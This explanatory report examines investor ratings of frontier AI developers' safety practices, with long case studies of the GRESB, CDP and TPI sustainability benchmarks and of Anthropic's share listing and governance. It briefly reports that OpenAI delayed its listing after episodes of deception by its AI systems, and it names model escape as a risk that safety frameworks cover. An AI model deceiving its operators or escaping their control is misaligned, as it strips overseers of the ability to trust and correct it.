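# Investor ratings of frontier AI developers' safety practices: how they are designed and what they reward

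## Why investors rate AI developers, and how a rating is meant to work

An investor rating of AI safety practices compares how well AI companies manage the dangers of their own models, for people who own or might buy a stake in those companies. The idea comes from sustainability investing. Since the 2000s, pension funds and other large shareholders have backed ratings of companies' carbon emissions and buildings' energy use, hoping that managers ranked against their competitors will try to improve their rank. The practice is new to AI, and it is still unclear whether a developer raises its rating faster by adopting policies or by making its models safer.

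Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. The developer typically names a few kinds of catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its operators' control. For each, it sets the capability level at which the danger becomes serious, describes the tests for whether a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards it promises to have ready by then. The better frameworks also state who in the company decides and what happens if the safeguards are late. The developer writes these promises itself and can change them unless a law makes them binding.

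### What an investor stands to lose

Some of the best evidence of how a safety failure could cost shareholders money comes from the risks that developers' own lawyers list for investors. When Anthropic registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it gave 93 of the document's 335 pages to risk factors, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had used 38. American law requires companies to list such risks, and lawyers would rather list too many than too few, so these pages don't show how likely a safety failure is.

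Liability is the most obvious way that safety failures can hurt investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that people could sue it over harm from its models, and that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. Prosecutors from eight US states have already sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed certain risks and used inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

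One developer's mistake can bring regulation and reputational damage to others. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could lead to a public backlash and sweeping rules for the whole industry. Shareholders can't avoid that risk by choosing the most responsible developer. The risk of losing customers is more specific to each developer. Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from a small number of customers and distribution channels, and Mint reports that it tries to win business customers by emphasizing safety, so an incident of its own would damage the reputation it relies on to attract them.

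Investors who own shares across the whole market have a further reason to care about developers' safety practices. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, points out that seven companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, a standard basket of shares from rich countries. The other four fifths are banks, manufacturers, drug companies and other businesses, which would bear much of the cost of a large AI-enabled cyberattack. A pension fund that holds the whole index therefore loses money when a developer harms other companies in it. Someone who holds only the developer's shares lacks this reason and may prefer that the developer take the risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company devoted little of that text to risks to everyone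 else. A rating based only on risks to shareholders would have the same gap.

Caution also costs money. Anthropic warns shareholders that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. So how much caution an investor wants depends a good deal on what else it owns and how long it plans to keep its investment.

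### From criteria to conduct

A rating is meant to change a company's conduct in five steps. The rater chooses criteria, gathers evidence about each company and turns the evidence into a score. Investors then respond to the score, and the company changes its practices to score better. Each step can fail separately. If each succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

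The criteria have to track danger, which requires someone to decide first what good conduct is. Investors mostly haven't done so. Caldecott, who works on sustainable finance at Oxford, heard many calls for AI policies at a large investor conference in October 2026 but very little about what the policies should contain. That month, a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion in assets published joint expectations covering principles, board oversight, evidence of implementation and assessments of impact. Caldecott thinks the statement is important but notes that it leaves out the questions that divide investors. He lists fifteen, including whether developers should release their most capable models openly. Two investors could read the same score and want opposite things from the company if one fears catastrophe and the other fears moving too slowly.

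A rating's evidence has to be accurate and comparable between companies, which is hard when the developer holds most of it. Its score has to separate careful companies from careless ones, without letting easy items outweigh hard ones.

Investors then have four ways to respond, and each needs its own conditions:

- Price: investors pay less for the shares of a badly rated company. This bites only if enough money moves, and if the company needs to raise more.
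- Exclusion: investors refuse to hold the company at all. They must be free to leave, which a fund that tracks an index usually isn't.
- Voting: investors vote against directors or for shareholder resolutions. The votes must be able to carry, or at least to embarrass.
- Engagement: investors press the company through letters and meetings as well as votes and resolutions. Someone with authority has to be listening, and has to have a reason to give way.

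At the last step, the easiest way for a company to raise its score must also make its models safer. If a new document earns as many points as a month of extra testing, a sensible manager will choose the document. A rating can also work without any response from investors, because executives dislike getting a bad grade in public, and employees and regulators read the rankings too. This last condition still applies in that case.

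### The parts of a rating

A hypothetical rater might score AI developers on four indicators, or individually scored items: whether the developer has published a safety framework, whether it has published a whistleblowing policy, whether its board has a safety committee, and what share of a set of independent model tests its model passes. Each indicator has a weight, which is the share of the total score it can contribute. In this example, the framework and the tests count for 30% each, and the whistleblowing policy and the committee for 20% each. The first three are policy indicators, which a company satisfies by having a rule, plan, body or disclosure. The test result is an outcome indicator because it measures what happened, as a count of security incidents would.

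Developer A has the framework, the policy and the committee, but its model passes only 40% of the tests. It scores 30 + 20 + 20 + 12 = 82. Developer B has the framework but no policy or committee, and its model passes 90% of the tests. It scores 30 + 27 = 57. A scores 25 points higher even though its model passes fewer tests. If the rater instead gives each policy indicator 10% and the tests 70%, the same results give A 58 and B 73.

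A participation threshold is the minimum a company must do or disclose before the rater will score it, rank it or give it a label. For instance, a rater might rank only developers that let outsiders test their models. A non-response rule sets how the rater treats a company that doesn't answer. Suppose developer C ignores the questionnaire, but its website shows a framework and a board committee. If the rater treats silence as zero, C comes last. If the rater leaves C out, it publishes nothing about C, which helps a company that has something to hide. If the rater scores from public documents, C gets 50 points on the original weights, before any test result is counted.

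A's questionnaire answers and C's website are both self-reporting, because each company supplies the evidence about itself. In validation, someone else checks the questionnaire answers. For example, an auditor might ask whether anyone staffs the whistleblowing line.

### Who stands behind the score

Investors can run a rating, support one that others run, buy one, or simply read it. The difference affects who picks the criteria and why a company would bother to answer. A property manager who ignores a questionnaire from its own shareholders risks annoying the people who fund it, whereas an AI developer that ignores a think tank risks a bad headline. "Investor-led" is a fair name only for ratings that investors founded, govern or commission. The main schemes stand as follows:

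- GRESB scores property companies and funds, largely on energy and its management; pension funds founded it.
- The Transition Pathway Initiative, which asset owners lead, scores companies on climate from what they publish.
- CDP, a non-profit, sends companies a climate questionnaire with the support of investors.
- The World Benchmarking Alliance, another non-profit, scores technology companies, and a coalition of investors uses its work to press them on ethical AI.
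- Commercial agencies sell investors ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance risks or performance.
- Silicon Boundaries, a joint initiative of Oxford researchers and Theia Finance Labs, offers investors a framework for judging what AI companies do to society.
- The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives developers grades from a panel of experts, and investors are among its possible readers.
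- Several research groups score developers' safety frameworks, again for anyone to read.

### Investors' leverage in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on Thursday 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). On 29 October, Caldecott expected the listing "next week", and on 18 November Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*, described it as still ahead. Anthropic set its price range on 10 November and its final price, $83 a share, late on the 18th, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have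 to issue, which is why reported valuations differ.

OpenAI postponed its share sale in September and now expects to list in 2027, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). The company said the timing was not the most prudent after several episodes of cyberattacks and deception by its AI systems. Safety failures therefore delayed its access to public capital, though the company made the decision itself and no rating seems to have played a part. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, listed in June, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded for two decades.

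Anthropic's listing gives outside shareholders very little say in the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold a single special share, through a company of their own, that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to guard its mission and whose trustees have no financial stake, holds another share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. The founders' majority decides the other three seats, so outside shareholders choose no directors. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They also share the remaining 49.9% of the vote with the co-founders, who together own about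 1.7 billion ordinary shares, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, compared with about 980 million in the offering.

Lichtenberg explains that the founders' special share follows the split of the public vote if most of them can't agree, and that it lapses once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which may make it less secure than its board seats suggest.

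*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes how the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every OpenAI director and has a safety committee that can veto safety-related decisions. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, doubts that this constrains the company much, since nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. He also wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general to loosen the arrangement if it lowered the share price at a listing. In that case, investors' influence would work against a safety control.

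Share price is probably investors' stronger means of influencing Anthropic. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September and about $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, The Tech Portal reports. Its third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion. Unless revenue grows a great deal, Anthropic will likely need investors again, and a low share price would make raising money more expensive. So far there is no sign that a poor rating has lowered the price. The day after Johnson reported a "high risk" label, the shares opened 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), though one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of capital over years.

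The investors who might most want to exclude a developer can find it hard to do so because their funds track an index. Mark Levine, the comptroller who oversees New York City's pension funds, asked Anthropic to pause its listing until it had addressed safety and security concerns, but the listing went ahead. Daily Sabah reports that his funds held $330 billion, with only about $7 million exposed to Anthropic, but would automatically become long-term owners once the company joined the broad share index they track.

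Large investors had also grown quieter before the AI developers came to market. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that funds with an ESG or environmental theme took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. American regulators moved to scrap climate disclosure rules, Republican politicians attacked ESG, and Wall Street banks left their net-zero alliance, which then closed. SpaceX disclosed very little about climate in its prospectus and drew heavy criticism for the gas turbines at its Memphis data centres, but neither seems to have harmed its share sale.

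Investors have only partly retreated from climate issues. About a quarter of Big Tech shareholders recently voted for better climate disclosure, fewer than in the early 2020s but more than before the Paris climate agreement of 2015. One fund manager told Raimonde and Maxwell that European investors are asking about emissions as much as ever. Investors who are tired of climate targets may also still care about a risk that could lead to lawsuits within a year or two. But as of August 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, and both began preparing to do so because of a Californian reporting law.

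## GRESB: the property benchmark that pension funds started

GRESB, the Global Real Estate Sustainability Benchmark, scores property companies and funds every year on how they manage the environmental and social effects of their buildings. Buildings have electricity and gas meters, so GRESB can measure results more easily than most sustainability ratings can. It still gives most of its points for policies, data and certificates, and its staff now argue that this has to change.

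Designing Buildings' *Global Real Estate Sustainability Benchmark GRESB* dates GRESB's launch to 2009 and describes the organisation as investor-driven. Three pension investors, APG and PGGM in the Netherlands and the Universities Superannuation Scheme in Britain, founded it, working with researchers at Maastricht University. A pension fund may hold stakes in dozens of property funds, each with many buildings. It can't inspect them all, but it can ask every manager the same questions and compare the answers.

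GRESB BV, a Dutch company, runs the assessment, and a separate GRESB Foundation governs the rules. *Road to Performance*, a consultation paper by two GRESB employees (van Thiel and Desai, 2026), lists the members of the Foundation's board and standards committee. They include people from APG, PGGM and Canadian pension investors, as well as from property managers such as KKR and UBS and property companies such as Unibail-Rodamco-Westfield. GRESB is therefore still investor-led, but the property industry helps to choose the criteria it has to meet. Investors and property managers both pay to be members. When the Foundation asked for comments on new rules in 2026, half the responses came from members that GRESB scores and only 14% from investor members, according to GRESB's *Road to Performance Public Consultation Findings* (2026).

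Managers take part because their investors and some lenders look at the result. More than 170 institutional and financial investors use GRESB, according to The Business Times' *MPACT, Singapore Land enter top tier of global ESG benchmark* (2026). By the end of June 2026, the Singaporean group CapitaLand Investment and its listed funds had S$2.9 billion in loans whose terms depend on their GRESB metrics, so a better score can reduce the interest a borrower pays.

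### From questionnaire to score

Managers fill in the questionnaire online between April and the start of July, and their answers cover the previous year. For a portfolio of buildings already in use, GRESB (2025) gives 30 of the 100 points to a management part and 70 to a performance part. Buildings under construction have a separate benchmark.

In 2025 the management part had 35 indicators on the organisation's leadership, policies, reporting, risk management and employees, according to GRESB (2025). About two thirds of its points count as governance and the rest as social. A manager earns 1.5 points each for environmental, social and governance policies, 1 point for a sustainability committee and half a point for a grievance process.

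The performance part had 28 indicators in 2025. Managers enter energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, water and waste for each building. They also report their targets, risk assessments, dealings with tenants, building certificates and any outside review of their data. So this part includes many policy indicators as well as measures of performance.

*Advanced Ratings for Funds* (Cameron-Rastogi, van Thiel and Pyke, 2026), written by three GRESB employees, explains how GRESB turns a building's figures into points. GRESB first places the building in a benchmark group based on its type and location. If the typical building in that group does very badly on some measure, GRESB takes this as a sign of a difficult market and raises the group's scores. It never lowers scores in a group that does well. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to larger and more valuable buildings. The adjustment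 is meant to be fair to managers in difficult markets, but it allows two funds with quite different energy use to get the same score.

GRESB's software flags missing entries, contradictions and unusual numbers while the manager is typing. After submission, reviewers read the uploaded documents and judge whether they support the answers, as GRESB explained in a 2022 benchmark report. This can establish that a policy exists, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone follows it. GRESB says that under its 2026 rules it also reapplies last year's decision on a policy that it fully accepted, even if the manager has since changed the evidence or the answer. Reusing the decision saves everyone work but makes the check weaker.

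Software then calculates the score without any human judgement. Unite Group, a British student-housing company, received 29 of 30 points for management and 57 of 70 for performance on its 2025 scorecard, 86 in total (GRESB, 2026). Better management answers could have added only about one point.

The manager receives three further results along with the score:

- A rank in a peer group of similar portfolios. GRESB starts with the same country and building type, and widens the area until the group is large enough.
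- A star rating from one to five, which depends on the fund's position among all participants worldwide.
- The Green Star, a basic label for participants that do well in both the management and performance parts.

A newcomer can score highly. A warehouse near Seoul scored 91.5 in 2026, its first year, with full marks for management, five stars and the Green Star, according to *마스턴투자운용, 오피스·물류 '5스타' 획득* (양, 2026). It came second in a peer group of East Asian warehouses.

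### Newcomers, gaps and absentees

First-time participants may submit only the management part, which GRESB suggests for managers who don't yet feel ready to report on their buildings. According to GRESB's *Benchmark Report*, these participants get a score and a rank for that part but no stars. So a fund needs some building data to earn a star rating, although it can start its record with documents alone.

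Newcomers who did the full assessment averaged 68 points in 2025, against 79 for all portfolios in use, according to GRESB's *2025 Real Estate Assessment Results*. On average, participants gain 10 points in their second year. Some of that could come from better buildings, but it is easier to learn a questionnaire in a year than to renovate a portfolio. GRESB helps participants learn by offering to check submissions before the deadline, and in June 2026 it launched a tool that estimates how a building's figures will translate into points.

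A manager who leaves out data loses the points for it but can still get a high rating. Cameron-Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that a fund could have skipped water or greenhouse gas reporting in 2025 and still received five stars. GRESB is stricter about efficiency. A building can earn points for energy use that is already low only if the manager has data for at least 75% of the building. Managers may estimate some missing figures within set rules.

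The GRESB benchmark is voluntary, and funds that don't take part get no score or stars, though GRESB runs a separate assessment of public disclosure. A fund that expects to do badly can stay out unless its investors or lenders insist that it take part. This is probably a bigger gap in the scheme than any missing meter reading.

### Points for measuring energy and points for saving it

Only about 12 of GRESB's 100 points go directly to results on energy, emissions, water and waste. About 20 go to data coverage, the share of the portfolio for which the manager has those figures. Another 10 or so go to indirect signs of good results, mainly building certificates. The remaining 58 or so go to everything else, including policies, governance, targets and tenant programmes. These figures come from van Thiel and Desai, who want the weighting changed.

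GRESB gives 13.5 points for data coverage on energy and greenhouse gas emissions, and about 6.5 for results on them. Energy data coverage alone is worth 8.5 points, more than energy and emissions results combined, so a manager can earn more by finding out how much energy the buildings use than by using less of it. Having an outsider review the energy and emissions data adds about 3 points.

A hypothetical fund that earned every point except the 12 for results would score 88, just short of the 88.1 that Cameron-Rastogi and colleagues give as the line for five stars. A fund with complete data and perfect results but no policies, certificates or targets would score 32, or a few points more if someone had reviewed its data. It would get one star, since the line between one star and two is 67.4. Real funds are unlikely to look like either, because managers who collect good data usually act on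 it. But Cameron-Rastogi and colleagues confirm that a one-star fund could have excellent results on energy, carbon, water and waste.

It is reasonable to award points for data coverage because tenants hold the energy bills in many shops, warehouses and homes, and nobody can score a building's energy savings without that data. The points gave managers a reason to install meters and negotiate data-sharing clauses in their leases. Van Thiel and Desai credit them with steady gains, and average coverage of energy and emissions data now exceeds 75%. They also concede that data collection is only a means of measuring performance. The case for giving coverage this much weight gets weaker as coverage rises.

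Until 2025, GRESB scored results mainly by comparing each portfolio's improvement over the year with that of its benchmark group. This favours owners who buy and renovate inefficient buildings over those whose buildings are already efficient and have little left to improve. In 2025 GRESB added a second way to earn the energy points, which it had announced the year before (GRESB, 2024). A building now also earns them if its energy use per square metre is below the threshold that ASHRAE Standard 100, an engineering standard, sets for its climate and building type. In 2025, 22% of buildings earned points for being efficient and 19% for improving.

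### What five stars mean

GRESB gives five stars to the top 20% of participants each year, four stars to the next 20%, and so on down to one. If every participant doubled its energy use, a fifth of them would still get five stars. A fund can also lose a star just because others improved. The stars therefore show investors only how a fund performed relative to others that chose to take part.

The scores themselves, which are out of 100, are generally high. In 2026, portfolios in use averaged 85.2 in Oceania and 76.4 in the Americas, the lowest regional average, according to Green Building Council of Australia's *Oceania tops global GRESB rankings for sustainable real estate* (2026). Scores are so close together that small differences decide how many stars a fund gets. The band of scores that earns four stars shrank from 6.7 points in 2020 to 4.8 in 2025, and a couple of certificates could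 move a fund across it.

The stars also depend heavily on the type of building a fund owns. Cameron-Rastogi and colleagues found that 39% of office funds had five stars, compared with 14% of industrial funds and 13% of residential ones. They attribute such gaps partly to differences between sectors in data availability and in how well the questions fit. An office landlord often controls the heating and sees the bills, but a warehouse owner may have let the whole building to a single tenant who does both.

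Their paper amounts to GRESB's reply to these criticisms, and it tests three remedies on the 2024 and 2025 results:

- Fixed score bands. With equal bands of 20 points, most funds would have four or five stars. If five stars required at least 95 points, few would have them.
- Separate ratings by region or sector. These change many funds' stars, but some groups are too small to divide into five.
- Ratings on one theme, such as energy and carbon.

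About 80% of funds would keep the same number of stars under the energy and carbon rating. This may not mean that the overall score tracks environmental results well, because that rating also counted data coverage, which has more points than results. The match could mostly mean that funds with good paperwork also have good data. A rating based on results alone would be a better test.

GRESB planned to show the new ratings on a trial basis with the 2026 results and make them official in 2027, alongside the existing star ratings. Investors would then have several ratings to choose from, and managers could choose which to cite in press releases.

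### Do the buildings get better?

GRESB says that independent studies have found that companies and funds with higher scores tend to do better as investments, and that participation is also a strong indicator of fund returns. Its results page doesn't name the studies or describe their samples or methods, so the claim is hard to assess. Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that higher scores or participation caused the better returns. A large manager with new offices in good locations can more easily afford a sustainability team, and might well have earned higher returns without GRESB. Well-run funds may also be more likely to join, and comparing members with non-members can't remove this self-selection.

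The evidence on energy has a similar weakness. IPE Real Assets (2015) reported from GRESB's own figures that participants used 2.87% less energy in 2014 than the year before and emitted 3.04% less greenhouse gas. In Europe both fell by roughly 6%. The figures compare the same buildings in both years, so purchases and sales don't distort them. But they don't show what happened in similar buildings outside GRESB, which would also have benefited from a mild winter or a cleaner electricity grid.

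A convincing study would track buildings before and after their owners joined GRESB and compare them with similar buildings whose owners didn't. It would be more convincing if it focused on owners who joined because a new investor demanded it, since they didn't choose when to join.

More recent figures have the same problem. In 2026, 47.8% of buildings worldwide earned recognition for being highly efficient or for improving, compared with 41% the year before if no building was recognized for both. But the mix of buildings changes every year, and better data alone makes more buildings eligible.

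Rule changes make scores an even poorer guide to progress. S&P Global (2024) found that most of the 66 listed American property trusts that took part in 2024 had stable scores, but that more scores had fallen than risen. GRESB adjusts its rules a little every year, and in 2024 it tightened the criteria for recognising building certificates, so some of those trusts may have lost points without managing their buildings any worse. In 2025 the worldwide average rose by 3.1 points.

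Better evidence shows that managers produce what GRESB asks for. The share of participants with a net-zero policy rose from 72.4% in 2023 to 81.5% in 2025, and the share with a target rose from 50.4% to 66.4%. The share with a net-zero commitment fell slightly between 2024 and 2025. GRESB thinks this pattern shows managers moving from ambition to implementation, but one would expect the same pattern if managers were adding the documents that earn points. Regulators and clients were asking for similar documents in those years, so GRESB can't take credit for all of the rise either.

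### Moving points to results

Not all of GRESB's recent changes have favoured results. In 2026 it took 2 points away from measures that managers had carried out to save energy and water and reduce waste, and 1 point from another risk-assessment indicator. It added 1 point for net-zero targets and 2 for tenant programmes and lease clauses, according to its own summary. Those 3 points moved toward promises and agreements, although GRESB also tightened its requirements for net-zero targets and described the package as rewarding more credible, measurable performance. The benchmark for new construction also began to award 3 points for measuring the carbon emitted in making building materials and 2 for disclosing it, but none for emitting less.

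The larger change comes in 2028. Van Thiel and Desai proposed it in February 2026, arguing that scores had bunched near the top and that investors wanted to see measurable effects. In the long run they want 50–75% of the score to depend on results. Their first step would shift the points as follows:

| What earns points | 2026 rules | Proposal for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and emissions results | about 6.5 | 25 |
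| Energy and emissions data coverage | 13.5 | 10 |
| Outside review of that data | about 3 | 7.25 |
| Building certificates | about 8.5 | about 8.5 |
| 17 basic management practices | about 18 | 0, but required for stars |

The idea in the last row is probably the most useful in the proposal. Practices such as having a sustainability committee or an environmental policy are now so common that they no longer distinguish one fund from another. To get a star rating, a fund would need 80% of the points for these practices, but those points would not count toward its score. About 86% of participants already met that threshold in 2024.

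Managers supported the overall direction more than the details. In the consultation, 67% of respondents supported the long-term target and 11% opposed it, but only 16% felt prepared for the new rules. A smaller majority, 56%, supported making the basic practices a condition for stars, while 24% opposed it, largely because it might put off small firms and newcomers. GRESB replied that a fund that didn't meet the condition would still get a score.

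Respondents also pointed out that managers don't fully control their results, since emissions depend on the local electricity grid, and energy use depends on the climate and the tenants. Some worried that more points for outside review would favour firms that can afford it. These objections are fair and will apply to any rating that shifts from scoring policies to scoring results. GRESB promised to allow for such differences where possible and to build data quality into the scoring of results. Each allowance will make it harder to tell from a score how much energy a building uses.

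GRESB has since released the final rules. According to IREM (2026), an American property managers' institute that sells a building certificate, decarbonisation results will count for 30 points, more than GRESB had proposed. Some of those points may still depend on data quality. Certificates will count for 4 points instead of 8.5, after 64% of respondents said they expected certificates to carry less weight. The 2027 rules are unchanged, and IREM is advising owners to apply for its certificate by the end of 2026, while it still earns the old number of points. The new rules will first apply to energy that buildings use in 2027, 18 years after GRESB began.

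## Climate benchmarks: asking companies or reading what they publish

Climate benchmarks compare how large companies manage their greenhouse gas emissions and, in some cases, whether those emissions are falling fast enough. CDP, formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, grades companies' answers to its questionnaire. The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), which pension funds and other asset owners founded with the London School of Economics, assesses companies using what they publish. TPI also reports a company's management and its emissions separately, whereas GRESB combines policies and results in one score.

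### CDP's questionnaire

More than 540 financial institutions with over $110 trillion in assets backed the questionnaire in 2026 and asked more than 43,000 organisations to answer it, according to CDP. In 2025, CDP counted 640 investors with $127 trillion. The investors endorse the request, but CDP writes the questions and decides what a good answer is. Companies pay CDP a fee to take part.

For the climate grade, CDP scores a company's answers at four levels. Disclosure measures how complete the answers are, and awareness measures how thoroughly the company has worked out what climate change means for its business. Management requires evidence of action. Leadership requires best practice, such as a public transition plan in line with 1.5°C of warming, with the company tracking its progress. CDP (2024) set these minimum scores for each climate grade:

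| Level | Lower grade | Higher grade | To reach the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | D-: 1% | D: 50% | 80% |
| Awareness | C-: 1% | C: 45% | 80% |
| Management | B-: 1% | B: 45% | 80% |
| Leadership | A-: 1% | A: 80% | – |

A company that scores 95% on disclosure, 78% on awareness and 90% on management gets a C, because it needed 80% on awareness to reach the next level. Its management score isn't counted. CDP designed the scoring this way so that a company can't make up for neglected areas with a few excellent ones. A company must also meet essential criteria at each level above disclosure. If it fails one, it stays at the level below, however many points it has.

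CDP's 2026 guidance keeps both conditions, though the exact percentages may have changed. In 2024 CDP set provisional percentages and reserved the right to change them until it released the grades, so that the spread of grades would reflect companies' overall progress. So when a company submitted its answers, it couldn't be sure what score it would need.

CDP has become more lenient with companies that don't respond. In 2022 it gave an F to more than 29,500 companies that didn't respond or said too little, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022). A company that doesn't answer a request from investors now gets the status "Did not disclose" instead. According to CDP's *FAQs*, this status doesn't reflect how the company treats the environment. CDP doesn't look for public evidence to replace the missing answers.

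Under CDP's 2024 rules, neither its staff nor its scoring partners verify the information companies submit. Software does most of the scoring, and trained partners read the free-text answers. Some companies also pay for a service that includes a CDP review of their draft before the deadline, which probably improves their answers more than their environmental performance. CDP is fairly open about these limits, and its guidance describes the grade as a measure of the quality and maturity of disclosure, not of absolute environmental performance.

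The answers also became harder for outsiders to check at the end of 2024, when CDP closed a system that let anyone with a login read a limited number of public responses. CDP says journalists now have to ask its media team, and most other members of the public need a data licence.

In 2026, 5% of the companies that CDP scored got an A on climate and a quarter got a C or D, according to Exame's *Três empresas brasileiras recebem nota máxima em avaliação ambiental global; saiba quais* (2026), so about 70% must have scored between B- and A-. These percentages exclude companies that didn't answer.

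### TPI's two measures

According to the Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), the Church of England's investing bodies committed in May 2015 to develop a tool for judging companies' progress towards a low-carbon economy, and launched TPI with other asset owners in January 2017. The TPI Centre's *TPI State of Transition Report 2024* (2024) reports that 152 investors had pledged their support by August 2024. The TPI Centre, at the London School of Economics, does the research. FTSE Russell, an index business owned by the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), supplies the data on management.

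The management-quality measure places a company on a level from 0 to 5 using up to 23 indicators, according to LSEG's *Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) Management Quality Scores*. Each is a yes-or-no question, and a company has to satisfy all the indicators at one level before it can move up to the next. LSEG describes the lowest levels as follows:

- Level 0: the company doesn't recognise climate change as a significant issue for its business.
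- Level 1: it recognises climate change as a risk or opportunity and has a policy commitment to act.
- Level 2: it has set a target for cutting emissions and has published the emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys.

Levels 3 and 4 cover how far the company has built climate change into its operations and strategy, and Level 5 covers its plans for the transition. A company can move far up the levels by publishing the right documents, and Level 2 does not require its emissions to have fallen.

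TPI's other measure, carbon performance, compares a company's emissions with the path its industry would have to follow to meet a climate goal. TPI usually does this per unit of output, such as a tonne of cement, so that large companies don't look worse just for being large. Suppose the path for cement falls from 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne today to 0.4 in 2035. A company that emits 0.7 today is above the path. If it promises to reach 0.4 by 2035, TPI will count it as aligned for 2035, even though it hasn't yet changed any of its kilns.

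Carbon performance is only partly an outcome measure, because the figures for later years depend on the company's own targets rather than measured emissions. According to Sustainable Investor, only about a third of 554 large companies were on a 1.5°C path for 2027–28, and 56% weren't on course for a path below 2°C by 2050. The other 44% include companies that have so far only promised to get there.

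A company can score very differently on the two measures. An airline, for example, can have a climate committee, a target and a full set of emissions figures while its planes still burn kerosene. TPI Centre's *Raising the bar* (2023) found that airlines and oil and gas are among the best-performing sectors on management quality, even though they are among the hardest to decarbonise. Their difficulties show up in carbon performance.

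Holcim, a Swiss cement maker, does well on management while its emissions remain very high. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from the limestone as well as from the fuel, so even well-run producers emit a great deal. In 2026 Holcim announced its sixth A for climate from CDP. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' targets against climate science, has also validated Holcim's targets for 2030 and 2050. The A is good evidence that Holcim reports thoroughly and has a plan. An investor who wants to know whether its emissions per tonne fit a 1.5°C path would need a measure like TPI's carbon performance.

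If TPI averaged its two measures, a company with full marks for management and none for emissions would tie with a company with the reverse, though investors would want to treat the two differently. The average would also count some targets twice, because a new target can both satisfy a management indicator and lower the company's planned emissions.

Investors can use only one of the measures even when they are kept apart. The Pension Protection Fund, which pays British workers' pensions when their employer goes bust, built TPI's management scores into the index for its climate-aware share portfolio and used them in voting decisions, according to its *Climate Change Report 2022/23*. A company in that portfolio has a financial reason to improve its management score, even if its emissions don't fall.

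### Climate Action 100+

Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors, more than 600 at one count, that presses some of the world's largest corporate emitters to cut emissions. It picked its first 100 companies in December 2017 and later expanded the list to 168. Hastreiter (2024) points out in *Investor coalitions and climate action* that companies couldn't volunteer or opt out. With GRESB and CDP, a company that expects to do badly can decline to take part.

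For the coalition's Net Zero Company Benchmark, TPI's researchers compare each company's disclosures with a list of indicators and show the results as traffic lights (Climate Action 100+, 2025). The World Benchmarking Alliance supplies assessments for some indicators on governance and performance (Climate Action 100+, *Methodologies*). Other data providers use their own methods to make separate alignment assessments (Climate Action 100+, 2024). These cover matters beyond what a company has disclosed, such as its investment plans and lobbying. The coalition therefore also avoids combining promises and conduct in a single grade.

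Investors use the traffic lights to decide what to raise with companies. When a company gets a red light on short-term targets, they have something specific to ask for in a meeting. If the company refuses, they have a reason to support a shareholder resolution or vote against a director.

### Do high scorers cut their emissions?

The most favourable evidence for management scores comes from FTSE Russell. *Deliberate decarbonisation*, by Rocamora, Jain and colleagues, compared the TPI management scores of companies in the FTSE All-World share index with yearly changes in their total emissions and carbon intensity, counting emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. Other things being equal, high scorers were more likely to cut emissions and made larger cuts. FTSE Russell supplies the data behind these scores, so it has an interest in their being useful. The study also can't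 show that better management caused the cuts, since companies whose emissions are already falling will readily publish targets.

An investor might do about as well by looking at companies' emissions. In *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, a global study, Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026) found that past emissions were by far the best predictor of future ones. But they also found that adopting a science-based target led to cuts, which they present as causal evidence in favour of credible, externally validated targets.

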